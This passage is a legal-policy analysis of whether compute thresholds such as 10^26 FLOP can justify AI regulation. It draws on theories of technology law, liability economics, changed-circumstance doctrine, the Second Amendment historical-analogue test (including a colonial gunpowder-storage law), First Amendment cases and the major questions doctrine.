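The law professor Orin Kerr argued in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that judges make such decisions to keep a steady balance between police power and privacy. They tighten the rules when a new tool or habit makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosen them when it makes evidence much harder to get. The Court loosened the rules for cars in *Carroll v. United States* (1925), letting police search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause, because a suspect could drive to another county before officers found a judge. Changed facts can therefore support more government power as well as less. Even *Bruen*'s historical test for gun laws allows a more flexible comparison after dramatic technological change.

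The theory requires judges to identify the old balance, and they can disagree about what it was. Kerr measures from an imagined "Year Zero", before police or criminals had any special tools. But in *Chatrie*, Gorsuch asked why an hour or two of digital tracking invades a person's privacy when an officer who tails the same person for the same time does not. Judges can also act too early, before anyone knows how people will use an invention, so Kerr advises them to wait until the technology settles. More fundamentally, the theory describes how courts restore an earlier balance, so it offers little guidance where an invention creates a danger with no earlier counterpart.

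Defenders of compute thresholds can point to at least one earlier balance that AI could upset. Few people have had the expertise to make a biological weapon, and governments have relied on that scarcity, much as ordinary people relied on the cost of surveillance. If a model supplied the expertise, existing criminal laws would protect people less, even though their wording had not changed. Defenders would need to show that models supply this expertise, and that models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP do so more than others.

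### The case for general law

*Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), a short paper by the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook, is the best-known argument against technology-specific law. Easterbrook observed that many court cases involve horses, including disputes over sales, races, kicks and veterinary care. But he argued that a course on "the law of the horse" would teach students less than courses on contract and injury law, whose principles explain all those cases and many others. He thought the same of the internet, and warned that legislators err most easily when a technology is changing fast. The reforms he did support were clear rules, property rights where none yet existed, and institutions that help people strike bargains.

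The law professor Gregory Dickinson makes a similar case about AI in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He describes a historical pattern in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press, then required papal approval for new books and drew up a list of forbidden ones. English monarchs licensed printers and censored their work. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines would spread "brain-rot", and in 1954 Senate hearings on comic books and juvenile delinquency frightened publishers into censoring themselves.

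Most of these examples concern dangerous ideas, and only the elevator concerns physical safety. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854 by standing on the platform while an assistant cut the rope. Courts then handled elevator accidents under the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures added statutes that now look odd. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But early elevator laws also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which address obvious causes of fatal accidents. Dickinson grants that unwise safety standards are not the main problem and focuses more on how legislatures and agencies work.

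Dickinson accepts that new technology often calls for some legal innovation but thinks it seldom calls for new substantive law, and he is persuasive about the everyday harms of AI. If a chatbot falsely states that a mayor went to prison for bribery, liability for defamation depends on whether the company was at fault and kept publishing the statement. It does not matter that no human composed it. If a self-driving car crashes and nobody can find the faulty line of code, a court can presume negligence if such accidents ordinarily happen only through carelessness. It could also hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault.

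Dickinson argues more broadly that specific statutes do harm, starting from the limits of what legislators can know. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, much of it unspoken, so no central body can collect it. Dickinson gives the example of alcohol. After a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people, so he sees little hope that legislators can judge the harms and benefits of new AI tools. This objection is strong against a law that dictates how developers must build a model, but weaker against a duty to report incidents and publish safety plans, because that duty only requires developers to share knowledge they already have.

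Dickinson also expects large companies to shape the rules in their own favor, because they have far more at stake than any single voter and officials depend on them for expertise. His main example is California's privacy law of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to avoid a ballot initiative, drew partly on language from lobbyists, and imposed compliance costs that large companies could bear more easily than small ones. The state AI laws avoid some of this by reserving their heavier duties for developers with large revenues. Yet they also let each developer write its own safety framework, a kind of document the largest laboratories were already publishing. This fits Dickinson's description of dominant firms turning their internal practices into legal standards.

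Defenders of compute thresholds most need to answer the objection that rules ossify, meaning that they harden and go out of date. Agencies must go through so much analysis and litigation that a rule can be obsolete before it takes effect. The danger is greatest with fixed criteria, such as a speed limit or a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a standard such as "reasonable care" leaves the details to whoever judges the case later. Dickinson cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 as a warning. Congress aimed it at hackers who broke into sensitive systems, then extended it in 1996 to almost any machine connected to the internet. By the time every office worker had a computer, prosecutors could plausibly read the Act as making it a crime to check personal email against an employer's policy. The Supreme Court did not rule out that reading until *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

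### What general law takes for granted

Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard Law School, answered Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999). He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the way the physical or digital world is built. A law against selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop because the assistant can see that a customer is a child. In the 1990s, a website's operator could not tell how old a visitor was. The same law applied in both places, but it relied on the unstated assumption that sellers could see their customers.

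Lessig's argument explains *Kyllo* and *Carpenter* as well as it explains the internet, and it exposes a gap in the case for relying on general law. Common-law principles may be timeless, but how much they protect people depends on circumstances that change. Such a change doesn't by itself justify a new statute, because engineers can sometimes restore the lost protection by redesigning the technology, as Google in effect did when it moved location records onto people's phones.

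Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, described the problems more exactly in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). A new technology may make possible conduct that needs its own rule. It may leave people uncertain how an existing rule applies, or cause that rule to cover too much or too little. It may also make a rule obsolete, because the reason for it no longer exists or because nobody can enforce it any longer.

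Bennett Moses's categories show why Easterbrook's side and Lessig's side are often arguing about different problems. Defamation by chatbot is mainly a problem of uncertainty, which courts are good at resolving one case at a time. The computer fraud statute came to cover too much, and a court could narrow it. Supporters of compute thresholds claim instead that training very capable models is new conduct that needs its own rule because existing law acts too late. Bennett Moses later warned against treating "technology" as a target of regulation, and her scheme requires a rule's supporters to name the problem it solves.

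### Harm too large to pay for

Dickinson wants the law to respond to injuries after they happen, through lawsuits and public enforcement, rather than require permission in advance. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better where companies know more than regulators about the risks they create, and that it costs less to run because courts act only when someone has suffered harm. He argued that regulation works better where companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or where victims would often fail to bring a successful claim.

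A company's inability to pay matters because it weakens the motive to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by Δp. Let H be the harm the disaster would do and A the developer's total assets. The precaution is worthwhile for society if

c < Δp × H

but a developer that responds only to the threat of being sued will pay for it only if

c < Δp × min(H, A)

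because a court cannot collect more than the developer owns. To take invented figures, let the harm be $500 billion, the developer's assets $10 billion, and the reduction in risk one-tenth of a percentage point a year. Society should spend up to $500 million a year on the precaution, but the developer has a financial reason to spend only $10 million.

A solvent company that faces a small chance of an enormous judgment still has reason to avoid it, so rarity alone does not make liability ineffective. But rarity does weaken the process Dickinson most admires, in which judges refine the common law by deciding many similar disputes, as they did with elevators and with Toyota cars that accelerated by themselves. If a type of disaster happens once in fifty years, judges will have no disputes to learn from.

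The size of the harm is the bigger difficulty. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk begins at $1 billion in property damage, and the largest AI companies could pay a judgment of that size. None could pay for a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, which David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Proving a developer liable would also be hard, because the developer would blame the criminal who misused its model. The criminal would probably have no money to pay damages.

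Dickinson does not discuss defendants who cannot pay. He suggests that people insure themselves against injuries for which nobody is at fault, but such insurance compensates victims without making developers more careful. Insurers also limit how much they will cover. When the American nuclear industry began, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

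The law professor Gabriel Weil offers a better answer from the liability side in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still have the money. He would also require them to carry insurance. These measures could close much of the gap if small accidents come before the large one and juries can estimate how bad things might have been. Neither is certain, and compulsory insurance is itself a rule that applies before any harm.

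Dickinson therefore has the stronger argument about ordinary injuries, but not about harms too large for any developer to pay for. The risk of these larger harms supports having some rule in advance, but it doesn't show that training compute should trigger that rule. It also supports disclosure more readily than prohibition, because safety frameworks and incident reports would give a later court evidence of whether a developer had taken care. A cap on training compute conflicts directly with Dickinson's principle, and its supporters have to show that even a well-informed court would act too late.

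### When the facts change again

Changed circumstances can also justify ending a rule. After the First World War, Washington had too few homes for the people working there, and Congress controlled rents in the city. The Supreme Court upheld the controls in 1921 as a response to an emergency. Congress kept extending them, and the owners of an apartment building called the Chastleton sued over an August 1922 order that cut their rents. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Holmes wrote that a law whose validity depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends, even if it was valid when passed. He thought the shortage was probably over by 1924, but the Court sent the case back for a trial court to find out what conditions had been in 1922.

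The Court repeated the principle in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). Congress had banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable fat in place of the cream, as unhealthy and easy to pass off as real milk. The Court upheld the ban because Congress could reasonably have believed this, but added that a challenger may attack a law that rests on particular facts by proving that those facts no longer exist. Carolene Products, by then renamed Milnot, did so in 1972. A federal court in Illinois found that the ban was no longer rational because the market had changed so much, with shops lawfully selling similar imitation products.

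*Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) is the closest parallel to a compute threshold, because it concerned a numerical formula. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. The formula covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election. Congress later added data from 1968 and 1972, but in 2006 it renewed the requirement for 25 years without updating the formula. By then Black voter registration in Mississippi had risen from 6.7 per cent to 76.1 per cent, slightly above the white rate. The Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, reasoning that Congress must justify such a burden by current needs.

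A company could not simply rely on that ruling. The majority based it largely on the equal standing of the states, which a private developer cannot claim, and required Congress to justify the formula with current evidence. An ordinary economic regulation would fall under *Carolene Products*, which requires the challenger to prove that the facts supporting the law no longer exist. One company succeeded in doing so in 1972, 34 years after its first defeat. A compute threshold could therefore remain in force long after the reasons for it have ceased to apply, unless the legislature changes it. This is why duties in AI laws to review and update thresholds matter.

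The case for a rule based on changed circumstances weakens if those circumstances change again. The case for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends on models above it being more dangerous than those below. If developers learn to produce the same abilities with a hundredth of the compute, the threshold will miss the kind of models that worried legislators. If training runs above the threshold become routine, it will cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. *Kyllo* has a similar weakness, since it protects homes from devices that are "not in general public use", and anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

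Judges may also misread a change in the facts. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Shelby County*, compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. She argued that voting had become fairer partly because the Voting Rights Act was working. Judges could make the same mistake about AI laws. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, opponents will say the danger was imaginary, supporters will say the rules prevented one, and the lack of disasters will be consistent with both claims.

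## Tests that require a historical counterpart

The strictest American test that requires a historical analogue comes from the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. The test does not govern AI rules, because training a model is neither keeping nor bearing a weapon, but free speech law contains a milder version that could apply to AI. In the gun cases, judges also argue about how closely an old law must match a new one, a question that arises whenever someone defends a new rule by citing an older one.

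### The presumption and the search for analogues

The test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Assn., Inc. v. Bruen* (2022). New York gave an unrestricted licence to carry a handgun only to people with "proper cause", meaning a special need to defend themselves. Robert Nash, who cited a string of robberies in his neighbourhood, got a licence only for hunting, target shooting and similar outdoor activities. Appeals courts had upheld most laws of this kind under intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court struck down New York's law by six votes to three and told lower courts to stop using intermediate scrutiny in gun cases.

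A court now begins with the Second Amendment's "plain text". If the text covers what the person wants to do, the court presumes the law is unconstitutional. An ordinary adult who wants to carry an ordinary handgun passes this step easily. The government must then show that its law is consistent with the country's historical tradition of gun regulation, and evidence that the law saves lives does not meet that burden.

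Governments usually meet this test by citing similar historical laws. Any two laws are alike in some respect, so Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, had to specify which similarities matter. He noted that a green truck and a green hat are similar in colour but not as things a person can wear. For gun laws, he chose two measures, how a law burdens armed self-defence and why it does so. The old law need not be a "historical twin". For example, early legislatures banned weapons from courthouses and polling places, and a modern legislature may extend the ban to similar places. But New York could not treat all of Manhattan as such a place merely because it is crowded and well policed.

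### Old problems and new ones

*Bruen* set out two approaches. If a law addresses a problem that has existed since the eighteenth century, the lack of a similar early law is evidence against it. Evidence that earlier generations dealt with the problem by materially different means, or rejected a similar proposal on constitutional grounds, also counts against the law. Thomas's example was the District of Columbia's handgun ban, which the Court had struck down in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008). He reasoned that gun violence in crowded places was not new and that the founders could have banned handguns themselves.

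This is the same inference as in *Printz*, applied to a right instead of a power of Congress. It has the weakness that Barrett called a "use it or lose it" view of legislative power.

The other track is for "unprecedented societal concerns or dramatic technological changes", which the Court said in *Bruen* may require "a more nuanced approach". Wang (2025), in *Bruen's "Nuanced Approach"*, points out that the Court never explained how new a concern or technology must be to qualify, or what the approach involves. Lower courts have given conflicting answers.

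### From matching laws to matching principles

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) made the test easier to satisfy. A Texas court had put Zackey Rahimi under a restraining order after he dragged his girlfriend back to his car in 2019 and fired a gun as she fled. Police later suspected him of at least five more shootings, searched his home, and found a pistol and a rifle. Federal law bars people under such orders from having guns, and Rahimi was convicted. A federal appeals court threw out the conviction because none of the old laws the government cited was close enough to the modern one.

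The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that some courts had misunderstood *Bruen*, which was never meant to suggest "a law trapped in amber". The amendment protects modern weapons as well as muskets and sabres, and by the same logic it permits modern regulations. A new law must be consistent with the principles behind the old ones. Roberts relied on old laws that required people who threatened others to post a bond for their good conduct, and on laws against going about armed to terrify others. Neither was aimed at domestic abusers, but together they supported the principle that a government may disarm someone who poses a credible threat to another person. *United States v. Rahimi*, a commentary in the *Houston Law Review*, describes this analysis as broader and more impressionistic than the appeals court's.

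Thomas, who wrote *Bruen*, was the only dissenter. He described the problem as violence between individuals, a very old problem that earlier legislatures had handled by other means. Under that description, the law falls on the strict track and fails. Two years later Justice Alito, writing for the Court in another case, described Rahimi's conduct as distinctively modern, because the crime was having a gun while under a domestic-violence restraining order. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether a problem counts as new depends partly on how broadly a judge describes it. A compute threshold could likewise be described as a rule about training AI models or as a rule about dangerous inventions.

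The same uncertainty affects the principles. According to the American Constitution Society's *United States v. Rahimi*, justices who wrote separately in the case acknowledged that the Court had not settled what level of generality would be enough in future cases.

### Poachers and petrol stations

That question divided the Justices in the Supreme Court's *Wolford v. Lopez*. Hawaii seems to have issued only four licences to carry a gun between 2000 and 2018. When *Bruen* forced it to issue them more freely, it responded by changing a rule about property. At common law, anyone may enter a shop that is open to the public, armed or not, unless the owner objects. Hawaii made it a crime for a licence holder to bring a gun onto private property without the owner's express permission. On 25 June 2026, the Court voted six to three to strike down the rule as it applied to property open to the public.

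Alito's majority opinion set out three questions about any proposed analogue:

- How many jurisdictions adopted it?
- How widely did people accept it? Courts may have upheld it, or it may have been open, widespread and unchallenged.
- Is it "relevantly similar" to the modern law in how and why it restricts guns?

He made a concession on the last of these. Where a modern law addresses a situation that could not have arisen when the relevant amendment was adopted, "it is too much to demand such a close match" as a twin. The old law must still be similar enough for a court to infer that the new law is compatible with the right because people thought the old one was. This did not help Hawaii, since people were already able to carry guns onto other people's property in 1791, but it would help a government defending a rule about something that did not exist then.

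Under the concession, the old laws can be less similar to the new one, but there must still be several of them, and they must have been well accepted. Four other states had recently adopted the same default rule as Hawaii, but this did not help Hawaii's case because the test depends on what people understood in 1791 or 1868. Under this test, compute thresholds in some states would not help another state justify its own.

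Hawaii's best evidence was laws that Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and New York passed between 1721 and 1771. With some variations, they forbade people to hunt or carry guns on someone else's land without permission. The Justices largely agreed about what poachers did. Justices Barrett and Jackson, who were on opposite sides, cited the same article by the property scholar Maureen Brady on the injuries poachers caused. The Justices disagreed mainly about how to describe the laws' purpose.

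| What the colonial laws were for | Who described them this way | Result for Hawaii |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the distinctive harms of unauthorised hunting | Alito, for the majority | Loses |
| Dealing with a particular abuse of guns in the places prone to it | Barrett, concurring | Loses |
| Protecting landowners from the harm that armed people do on their property | Kagan and Jackson, dissenting | Wins |
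| Letting owners decide on what terms the public may enter | Hawaii | Wins |

Barrett thought "poaching" too narrow a description, because poaching was only the kind of gun misuse that colonial legislatures happened to face. She thought Hawaii's description too general, because it did not explain why the state had singled out guns. Her own principle allows rules against new abuses if, like the old laws, they address a specific danger and cover a limited area. Hawaii's rule covered every hardware store and petrol station, and she thought its purpose was to express most residents' dislike of guns in public. No other Justice joined this part of her opinion.

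Jackson answered by quoting Barrett's opinion in *Rahimi*, which said that old regulations reveal "a principle, not a mold". She also objected that Barrett had replaced Hawaii's stated reason for the law, respect for property owners' choices, with a less attractive one. She wrote that the test becomes "a shell game" if judges may redescribe both the old laws and the new one.

Barrett gave a reason for stopping where she did, which a bare label such as "hunting laws" does not. But the colonial statutes do not identify the specific danger and the limited area as the features that count. They also all require the owner's consent, which Justice Kagan treated as decisive on the question of how the laws worked. A judge needs some view of what matters about gun laws before drawing a conclusion from the old texts.

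### Drunkards and drug users

A week before *Wolford*, all nine Supreme Court Justices agreed on the result in *United States v. Hemani* (2026). Ali Hemani kept a gun at home and told federal agents that he used marijuana about every other day. Federal law bars any unlawful user of a controlled substance from having a gun. The government accepted the *Bruen* test and argued that early laws against "habitual drunkards" were a suitable analogue.

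Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion acknowledged that many of today's drugs were unknown in early America and that the comparison had to allow for this, but it still required the government to produce a comparable law. The analogy to early laws on "habitual drunkards" failed. That term applied only to people whose drinking left them unable to manage their affairs, and did not include John Adams, who drank a tankard of hard cider with his breakfast. The laws mostly aimed to make idle people work, to save families from financial ruin or to suppress scandal, and seldom to prevent violence. They also generally required a hearing before anyone lost their liberty, whereas the modern statute disarmed Hemani automatically.

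The gun statute in *Hemani* also relied on a proxy, as compute thresholds do. It identified dangerous people by a list of drugs that Congress had drawn up mainly to protect public health. The Court doubted that the list picked out violent people, since it covered a student who borrows a friend's Adderall to study for exams. The Court left open whether Congress could disarm users of a particular drug after finding that they pose a special risk. By that reasoning, a proxy that a legislature chose with the relevant danger in mind is easier to defend than one borrowed from another statute. Legislatures chose training compute with the relevant danger in mind, but they had far less evidence about it than Congress could gather about a drug.

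The lack of a hearing also has a parallel in AI rules. Developers can rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but the American state laws apply above their threshold regardless of what a developer can show about its model.

### Whether the test restrains judges

The Supreme Court presented the *Bruen* test as a way to keep judges from substituting their own views for the Constitution. The law professors Joseph Blocher and Eric Ruben argued in *Originalism-by-Analogy and Second Amendment Adjudication* (2023) that it had the opposite effect. The historical record does not determine which early law a court should compare with a ban on 3D-printed guns or on carrying guns in the subway, so judges choose one themselves, often without explaining the choice. Jackson made a similar complaint in *Hemani* and gave examples. One appeals court held that the federal ban on gun ownership by felons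 could not apply to a man convicted of failing to pay child support, and another held the same for a man who had lied to get food stamps. Two others have upheld the ban for nonviolent felons generally.

She also argued, persuasively, that the *Hemani* majority had returned to the older method without saying so. By asking whether a list of controlled drugs really identifies dangerous people, the majority was testing how well the law's means fit its purpose, which courts do openly under intermediate and strict scrutiny.

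The test has a serious defence. Alito recalled in *Wolford* that in the twelve years before *Bruen*, lower courts weighed the public interest in gun laws against the right to bear arms and rejected nearly every challenge. A right protects very little if a legislature can override it with any plausible safety argument. In the Court's view, the people who adopted the amendment already weighed these interests, and judges should not do so again because they have no special expertise in estimating the harms and benefits of gun laws. Smith, in *NYSRPA v. Bruen*, welcomed the decision for these reasons as a rebuke to the lower courts. Judges are also used to reasoning by analogy, and they need not resolve every historical puzzle, because they may decide a case on the evidence the parties present.

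The results so far are mixed. Justices who rarely agree reached the same outcome in *Rahimi* and *Hemani*, so the test does rule out some arguments. In *Wolford* they split six to three, with the Court's three liberals dissenting, as one would expect without a test. The test seems to work fairly well when the old laws are clearly similar to the modern one or clearly different from it, but in between, the result depends on how broadly the judges draw the comparison.

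The Court has agreed to hear two challenges to restrictions on semiautomatic rifles, and the law firm McGuireWoods expects a decision in June 2027. Technological change is likely to matter in those cases, as it does in the dispute over California's magazine limit.

The defence does not work well for AI. It depends on a constitutional text that singles out a right, and on a history of people settling how far that right extends. No clause of the federal Constitution mentions computation, and no earlier generation weighed the freedom to train large models against the danger of doing so. A judge who demanded a historical analogue for a compute threshold would therefore not be deferring to any decision the founders made.

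### A gunpowder limit and a compute threshold

If the Constitution protected computing as it protects guns, a developer could invoke the test to challenge a duty to report safety incidents once its training runs pass 10^26 operations. To meet the test, the state would look for an early law that attached a rule to a quantity of something dangerous, and the obvious candidate is a law on gunpowder.

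In March 1784 New York's legislature passed an act against the "pernicious practice" of keeping gunpowder in houses and shops. In the parts of New York City that the act covered, nobody could keep more than 28 pounds of powder in one place, and it had to be divided among four jugs or canisters holding no more than seven pounds each. Anything above that had to be stored in the public magazine. Twenty-eight pounds was enough for well over a thousand musket shots, far more than a household needed to defend itself. The act therefore mainly affected merchants rather than households, much as a compute threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out universities and small firms.

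The state could easily answer Alito's questions about numbers and acceptance. Philadelphia and Boston, the other large cities of the time, also regulated the storage of gunpowder. In *Brown v. Maryland* (1827), Chief Justice Marshall wrote that the power to order the removal of gunpowder "unquestionably remains, and ought to remain, with the States". *Heller* treated such laws as ordinary fire precautions, far less burdensome than a handgun ban.

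The reasons for the two laws are only partly alike. In both cases a private person accumulates something that becomes more dangerous in large amounts, and an accident would harm neighbours who never agreed to the risk. Both legislatures used a number that an inspector can check because they could not judge how careful each owner was. But gunpowder does its damage directly, and everyone in 1784 knew that a hundred pounds would do more harm than ten. Computation harms nobody by itself. The danger, if there is one, lies in what the finished model can do, and the link between that and training compute is the point in dispute. New Yorkers also had long experience of fires and explosions, while the legislators who chose 10^26 had no disasters to learn from. Dividing powder among several buildings makes each of them safer, but a developer can copy a finished model to any number of places without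 making any copy less capable.

The reporting duty has one clear advantage on the question of how a law burdens a right. Under *Rahimi*, a law with a permissible purpose may still fail if it restricts a right further than founding-era laws did. The New York act forbade people to keep excess powder on their premises, while a reporting rule lets the developer carry on training. But reporting is a different kind of burden, because the act required merchants to move their excess powder and did not require them to disclose anything.

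The closest early reporting duty is probably in the federal Militia Act of 1792, which required officers to report on the condition of their men's arms and ammunition, most of which the men had to supply themselves. The militia duty works like the AI rule, but its purpose was military readiness. The state might try to combine this law's method with the other law's purpose. *Wolford* allows a government to rely on a group of analogues, and in *Rahimi* the Court drew one principle from two kinds of law. But in *Wolford* Barrett refused to group the colonial hunting laws with gun restrictions that Southern states passed after the Civil War to control freed slaves, because laws with different reasons do not, in her view, stand for the same principle. By that reasoning, the state probably could not include the militia reports in its group of analogues.

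The outcome then depends on how a judge describes the gunpowder act. A judge who read it as narrowly as the *Wolford* majority read the hunting laws would call it a law about fire and strike down the reporting rule. Under Barrett's approach, the act would be a focused rule for places where a specific danger was greatest. A duty that applies only to the largest training runs might then qualify, if the state could show that the danger is greatest there. A judge who read the act most generally, as evidence that governments have always regulated dangerous quantities, would uphold almost any threshold.

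A cap on training compute resembles the gunpowder act more closely in form, since both set a maximum, but it would do worse under the test. The owner of a hundred pounds of powder could keep all of it as long as most of it stayed in the public magazine, while a compute cap would ban larger training runs everywhere. The nearest equivalent of the 1784 act would be a rule allowing very large training runs only in secure, publicly supervised facilities.

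### History in free speech cases

If courts demanded historical support for AI rules, they would more likely do so in free speech cases, because thresholds trigger duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and companies have begun to challenge AI laws under the First Amendment. History plays a smaller role in these cases. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, unless the speech belongs to one of a few unprotected categories, such as defamation or incitement.

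*United States v. Stevens* (2010) made it very hard to add new categories of unprotected speech. Congress had made it a crime to sell depictions of animal cruelty, and a court sentenced Robert Stevens to 37 months in prison for selling videos of dogfights. The government proposed that courts recognise new categories by weighing the value of the speech against its social costs. The Supreme Court called this idea "startling and dangerous" and looked instead for a tradition of leaving such depictions unprotected. It found that Americans had long punished cruelty to animals but had not treated depictions of it as outside the First Amendment. In *Bruen*, the Court later cited *Stevens* to show that its use of history was not unusual.

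The comparison omits that a government that finds no tradition loses a gun case, but in a speech case it only has to face scrutiny, which it can survive with good enough evidence. California tried to do so in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), after it banned the sale of violent video games to children. Justice Scalia's majority opinion found no tradition of shielding children from violent stories, citing the Grimm tale in which Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven. The Court then examined California's psychological studies, which showed at most a small correlation between violent games and aggressive feelings. The law failed because this evidence was weak and because the law did not restrict other violent media.

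Alito agreed with that result but not with the comparison to fairy tales. He warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as something older and more familiar, because its effects on society may only become clear with time. Supporters of AI regulation could use his warning, although he meant it as a reason for judges to be cautious, not as proof that a new medium is dangerous.

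In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), every Justice voted to uphold a federal law that bars registering a living person's name as a trademark without that person's consent. Steve Elster had wanted to register "Trump too small" for T-shirts. Justice Thomas's opinion relied on a long tradition of restricting trademarks in names and did not apply heightened scrutiny. Justice Barrett objected to looking for a historical counterpart to each restriction and thought the rule valid because it was reasonable in light of the purposes of trademark law. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, also rejected an approach based on history alone. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Roberts, accepted the historical argument but added that a rule of this kind might well be valid even without that history.

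Six of the nine Justices were therefore unwilling to require such a history before upholding the trademark rule, and the same nine still sit on the Court. If a developer challenged a duty to publish a safety framework, the state could not rely on a long tradition of AI disclosure and would have to justify the duty under whatever standard of review the court applied. The absence of earlier AI disclosure laws would not be enough to strike the duty down.

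## Old statutes used for new rules

A lack of precedent most weakens the case for a rule when a president or an agency claims to have found a new power in an old law. Everyone may agree that Congress could grant the power, so the court only has to decide whether Congress did. How officials have used the law since it passed is often better evidence than the absence of similar statutes, because most of Litman's reasons why Congress leaves powers unused do not apply to the executive. A president does not need a committee chair's consent to act under an existing statute, and has a strong incentive to search old statutes for authority because new ones are hard to get.

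Justice Frankfurter set out the reasoning in *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941). The Federal Trade Commission had tried to stop an Illinois candy maker from selling, within Illinois, packets whose contents depended on chance. The Commission had not claimed power over such local sales in its first two decades. Frankfurter wrote that an agency does not lose a power by failing to use it, but that if the power went unclaimed by "those who presumably would be alert to exercise it", that suggested Congress had never granted it. Scalia's inference in *Printz* also assumed that those who hold a power would be alert to use it, which is more believable about an agency than about Congress.

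### Two vaccine mandates and a power plant rule

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency or president needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise powers of vast economic or political significance. Courts applying the doctrine give extra weight to the novelty of a claimed power. Three decisions from 2022 show how the Supreme Court uses it.

In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Court voted six to three to block an order from the federal workplace safety agency. The order told employers with at least 100 workers to require either Covid-19 vaccination or weekly tests and masks, and it covered about 84 million people. The agency relied on a 1970 statute about "safe and healthful working conditions". The Court found it telling that the agency had never adopted a broad public health rule of this kind in half a century, and it repeated the line from *Free Enterprise Fund* about lack of historical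 precedent. The majority also distinguished between dangers that come from a job and dangers that people face everywhere. It accepted that the agency could regulate the virus where work made it especially dangerous, such as in a laboratory that studies the virus.

On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court voted five to four to let the health department require vaccination for staff at hospitals and nursing homes that take federal money. The majority conceded that this mandate was also new and went further than the department's earlier rules on infection, but accepted the lack of precedent because the department had never faced an infection problem on this scale. The statute let the department set conditions to protect patients' health and safety, and the department had long required hospitals to run infection control programmes. The four dissenters thought the statute's language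 too general to support a vaccine mandate.

The pandemic was equally new in both cases, and the dissenters in *NFIB v. OSHA* argued that its scope justified the workplace mandate too. The Court allowed the hospital rule because it extended what the department already did, for a purpose named in the statute. It blocked the workplace rule because the majority thought the rule turned a safety agency into a public health agency.

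*West Virginia v. EPA* concerned a section of the Clean Air Act that lets the Environmental Protection Agency set emission limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had previously based these limits on ways to make each plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it set limits that assumed a nationwide shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court held 6–3 that the agency lacked the power to do this. Chief Justice Roberts objected that the agency claimed to find this power in an old and little-used provision, that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme, and that the agency had no particular expertise in how the country should generate its electricity.

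No single feature triggers the major questions doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the Court considers an action's "history and breadth" and its economic and political significance, and is more likely to apply the doctrine when an agency claims a previously unrecognized power under a long-standing statute. The Court has not set a minimum cost, but the actions it has struck down include a pandemic ban on evictions, worth nearly $50 billion, and a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

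A rule's novelty can count against it twice. It helps persuade a court that the case is major, which raises how clearly the statute must authorize the rule. The court may then treat the same novelty as evidence that the statute is not clear enough. A judge who does both without noticing gives novelty too much weight.

### How clear the authorization must be

The statute does not have to describe the precise action, but it is not enough that the dictionary meaning of its words could cover it. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a law letting the education secretary "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency did not let him cancel the debts of millions of people.

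Justices who accept the major questions doctrine disagree about its purpose, which affects how clearly a law must grant a power. Justice Gorsuch sees the doctrine as protecting the Constitution's assignment of lawmaking to Congress. In his view, a court may reject a law's most natural reading if Congress did not state the power plainly. Justice Barrett sees the doctrine as a way of reading words in context. In *Nebraska*, she gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Those words could cover an overnight trip to an amusement park, but no sensible sitter would read them that way, unless perhaps the parent had left tickets on the counter. Barrett also counts past practice as context, so a court following her approach would consider how officials had used the law before and would not always require an explicit grant.

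### The tariff case

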